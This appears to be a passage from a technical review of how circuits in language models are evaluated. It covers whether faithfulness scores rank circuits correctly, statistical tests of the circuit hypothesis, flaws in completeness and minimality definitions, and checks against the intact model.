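*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* mainly tests whether higher faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits. It starts with known circuits for 14 tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings, acronym completion, and the ten InterpBench tasks. It then makes altered versions of each circuit, all the same size as the original, by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit with random components from outside it.

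Every circuit gets two scores, faithfulness and agreement. Faithfulness is measured by KL divergence on 100 prompts. Agreement is the share of 100 new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, even when the model is wrong. For Greater-Than, agreement is instead the share of valid answers. The paper calls a pair of circuits misranked if one has higher agreement but the other has higher faithfulness.

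When the replacement values were activations from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4% to 8% of the pairs of altered circuits on the four language-model tasks and 1% to 16% on InterpBench. The rates were higher for circuits from discovery methods. Each method was run 30 times per task, and circuits from the same method were compared. The table shows the share of pairs misranked on the four language-model tasks and, in brackets, the average loss of agreement in percentage points. Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

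| Method | Other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

A coin flip would misrank at most half of the pairs. Faithfulness misranks far fewer when ablation uses activations from other prompts, but only slightly fewer when it uses zeros.

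Many of the misrankings in the first column are too small to matter. Most of these tasks measure agreement over 300 answers, from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values each. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points, or two answers out of 300, and a new sample of prompts could easily reverse such a difference. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of five points or more.

The paper always measures agreement using activations from other prompts as replacement values, so part of the disagreement in the columns for averages and zeros only shows that different replacement values favour different circuits. Even with the same replacement values, the two scores can differ without either being wrong, because KL divergence covers the whole output and agreement covers only the answer. But changing the metric doesn't remove the problem, since logit difference and probability difference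 misranked 16% and 18% of the pairs in the same setting.

The clearest failures come from models with built-in circuits, where a wrong circuit can have higher faithfulness than the built-in one. In one InterpBench model, 129 of 180 altered circuits had higher faithfulness than the built-in circuit when activations were replaced with zeros, although they agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average. Only 2 of the 180 had higher faithfulness when the replacements were activations from other prompts, so how often this failure occurs depends heavily on the replacement values.

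The paper's explanation concerns the assumption that a circuit works the same way inside the intact model as it does when the values outside it are replaced. Replacing those values also changes the inputs of the parts inside the circuit, so one circuit may score higher only because the unusual inputs disrupt it less. To test this, the paper restored the intact model's values on some of the cut edges in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 pairs, it found a set of edges whose restoration made the better circuit score higher, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of edges was enough, typically all the cut inputs of a single node.

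This shows that the rankings are sensitive to the replacement values, but 96 out of 100 is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems. The search tried up to 50 sets of edges per pair, and the paper has no matched control, such as a measure of how often the same procedure would overturn a correct ranking. Restored values can also give the circuit information about the answer that it couldn't compute itself, so the paper uses restoration only as a diagnosis. It doesn't propose a new score or a new way to validate circuits, and it leaves open how to isolate a circuit without changing its inputs.

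### Statistical tests for finished circuits

The remaining assumptions are that a small circuit has few unnecessary edges and that nothing outside it matters. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such claims into statistical tests. They applied them to the two Tracr circuits and to hand-found circuits for IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings and induction. The three strictest tests are:

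- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts, here between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** after removal of the circuit, the score of what is left should be unrelated to the full model's score on the same prompt.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To find out how much useless edges matter, they add random paths to the circuit and remove one of the new edges again.

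The Tracr circuits passed the equivalence, independence and minimality tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. Passing equivalence or independence is weak evidence, because it only means that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss one.

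The Greater-Than and IOI circuits both failed on minimality. About half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. The ROC comparisons treated these circuits as the right answer, so a method may have been penalized for leaving out unnecessary edges.

The circuits did better in an easier test against random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits, which have about 3% and 1% of the model's edges, were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of them. This is less impressive than the sizes suggest, because a random circuit with 90% of the edges would still miss around a tenth of the important ones. The result rules out luck, but it doesn't show that the hand-found edges are the right ones.

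When circuits were removed using corrupted activations, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit changed the score more than removing the whole model did. One likely reason is that the remaining edges can shift the output towards a wrong answer, whereas a fully corrupted model often favours neither right nor wrong answers. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

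### Completeness

Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Their test damages the circuit and the full model in the same way and compares the results. For every set $K$ of the circuit's components, this difference should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model and $F$ is the task score. The simpler IOI circuit without negative heads failed this test despite high faithfulness, and Hanna and colleagues suspected that their circuit for naming categories had a similar gap.

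Testing every set of components is difficult because a circuit of 26 heads has 67 million sets, and one with 1,041 edges has about $10^{313}$. Wang and colleagues therefore tested random sets, groups of heads with the same role, and sets chosen by a greedy search to make the difference as large as possible. A circuit that passes these tests may still fail on an untested set.

In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training programme, showed that the definition also has odd consequences. In one of their examples, a task needs node A and either B₁ or B₂, and B₁ normally suppresses B₂. The circuit of A and B₁ matches the full model. Removing B₁ halves the circuit's score, but the full model switches to B₂ and loses nothing, so the circuit counts as incomplete even though B₂ contributes nothing in a normal run. They think one can argue for or against including such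 backups. Leaving B₂ out seems reasonable for a researcher who wants to know what the model does on ordinary prompts, but someone who plans to disable the behaviour needs to know about B₂.

In another example, node A does the task alone, and two further nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. With zeros as replacement values:

| Circuit | Task score | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
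| A | 1 | yes | yes |
| A and +1 | 0 | no | yes |
| A, +1 and −1 | 1 | yes | yes |

Removing a node from the circuit of A and +1 makes it complete, which is a strange result for a completeness test. The full circuit counts as minimal because removing either constant alone ruins the output, even though removing both does not. The same circuit is no longer minimal if the two constants are drawn as a single node. This exact example disappears with corrupted activations, because a constant node has the same value on both prompts, but nodes that cancel only approximately can still cause the problem.

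### What faithfulness can rule out

Even if all these objections hold, it is reasonable to require faithfulness. If a circuit can't reproduce the behaviour, either it lacks something the model needs or the test is unsuitable. Results from models with known mechanisms support this. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, the built-in InterpBench circuits gave the full model's answer 97% to 100% of the time, with activations from other prompts as replacement values. The hand-found IOI circuit did so 99% of the time, but the docstring circuit only 34%, which is good reason to think it is missing something.

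A correct circuit can score badly if the replacement values are unsuitable, as the InterpBench results with zeros showed. But a circuit that scores badly under several reasonable setups is hard to defend as an explanation. Many circuits can score well, so choosing among them takes other evidence.

Conmy and colleagues point out that ACDC only considers whether a path matters, so it leaves untested what information the edges carry. Causal scrubbing, an older technique that takes more compute, can also test a claim about what information a node represents. It does this by swapping in activations from prompts that should be equivalent if the claim is true.

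Researchers can also check a circuit against the intact model. Conmy and colleagues describe a study of how GPT-2 Small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In ACDC's circuit, two heads in the middle layers carry information from the name to the word "is", where two later heads pick it up. The researchers then ran the model with nothing replaced, and the middle heads did attend to the name and the later heads to "is".
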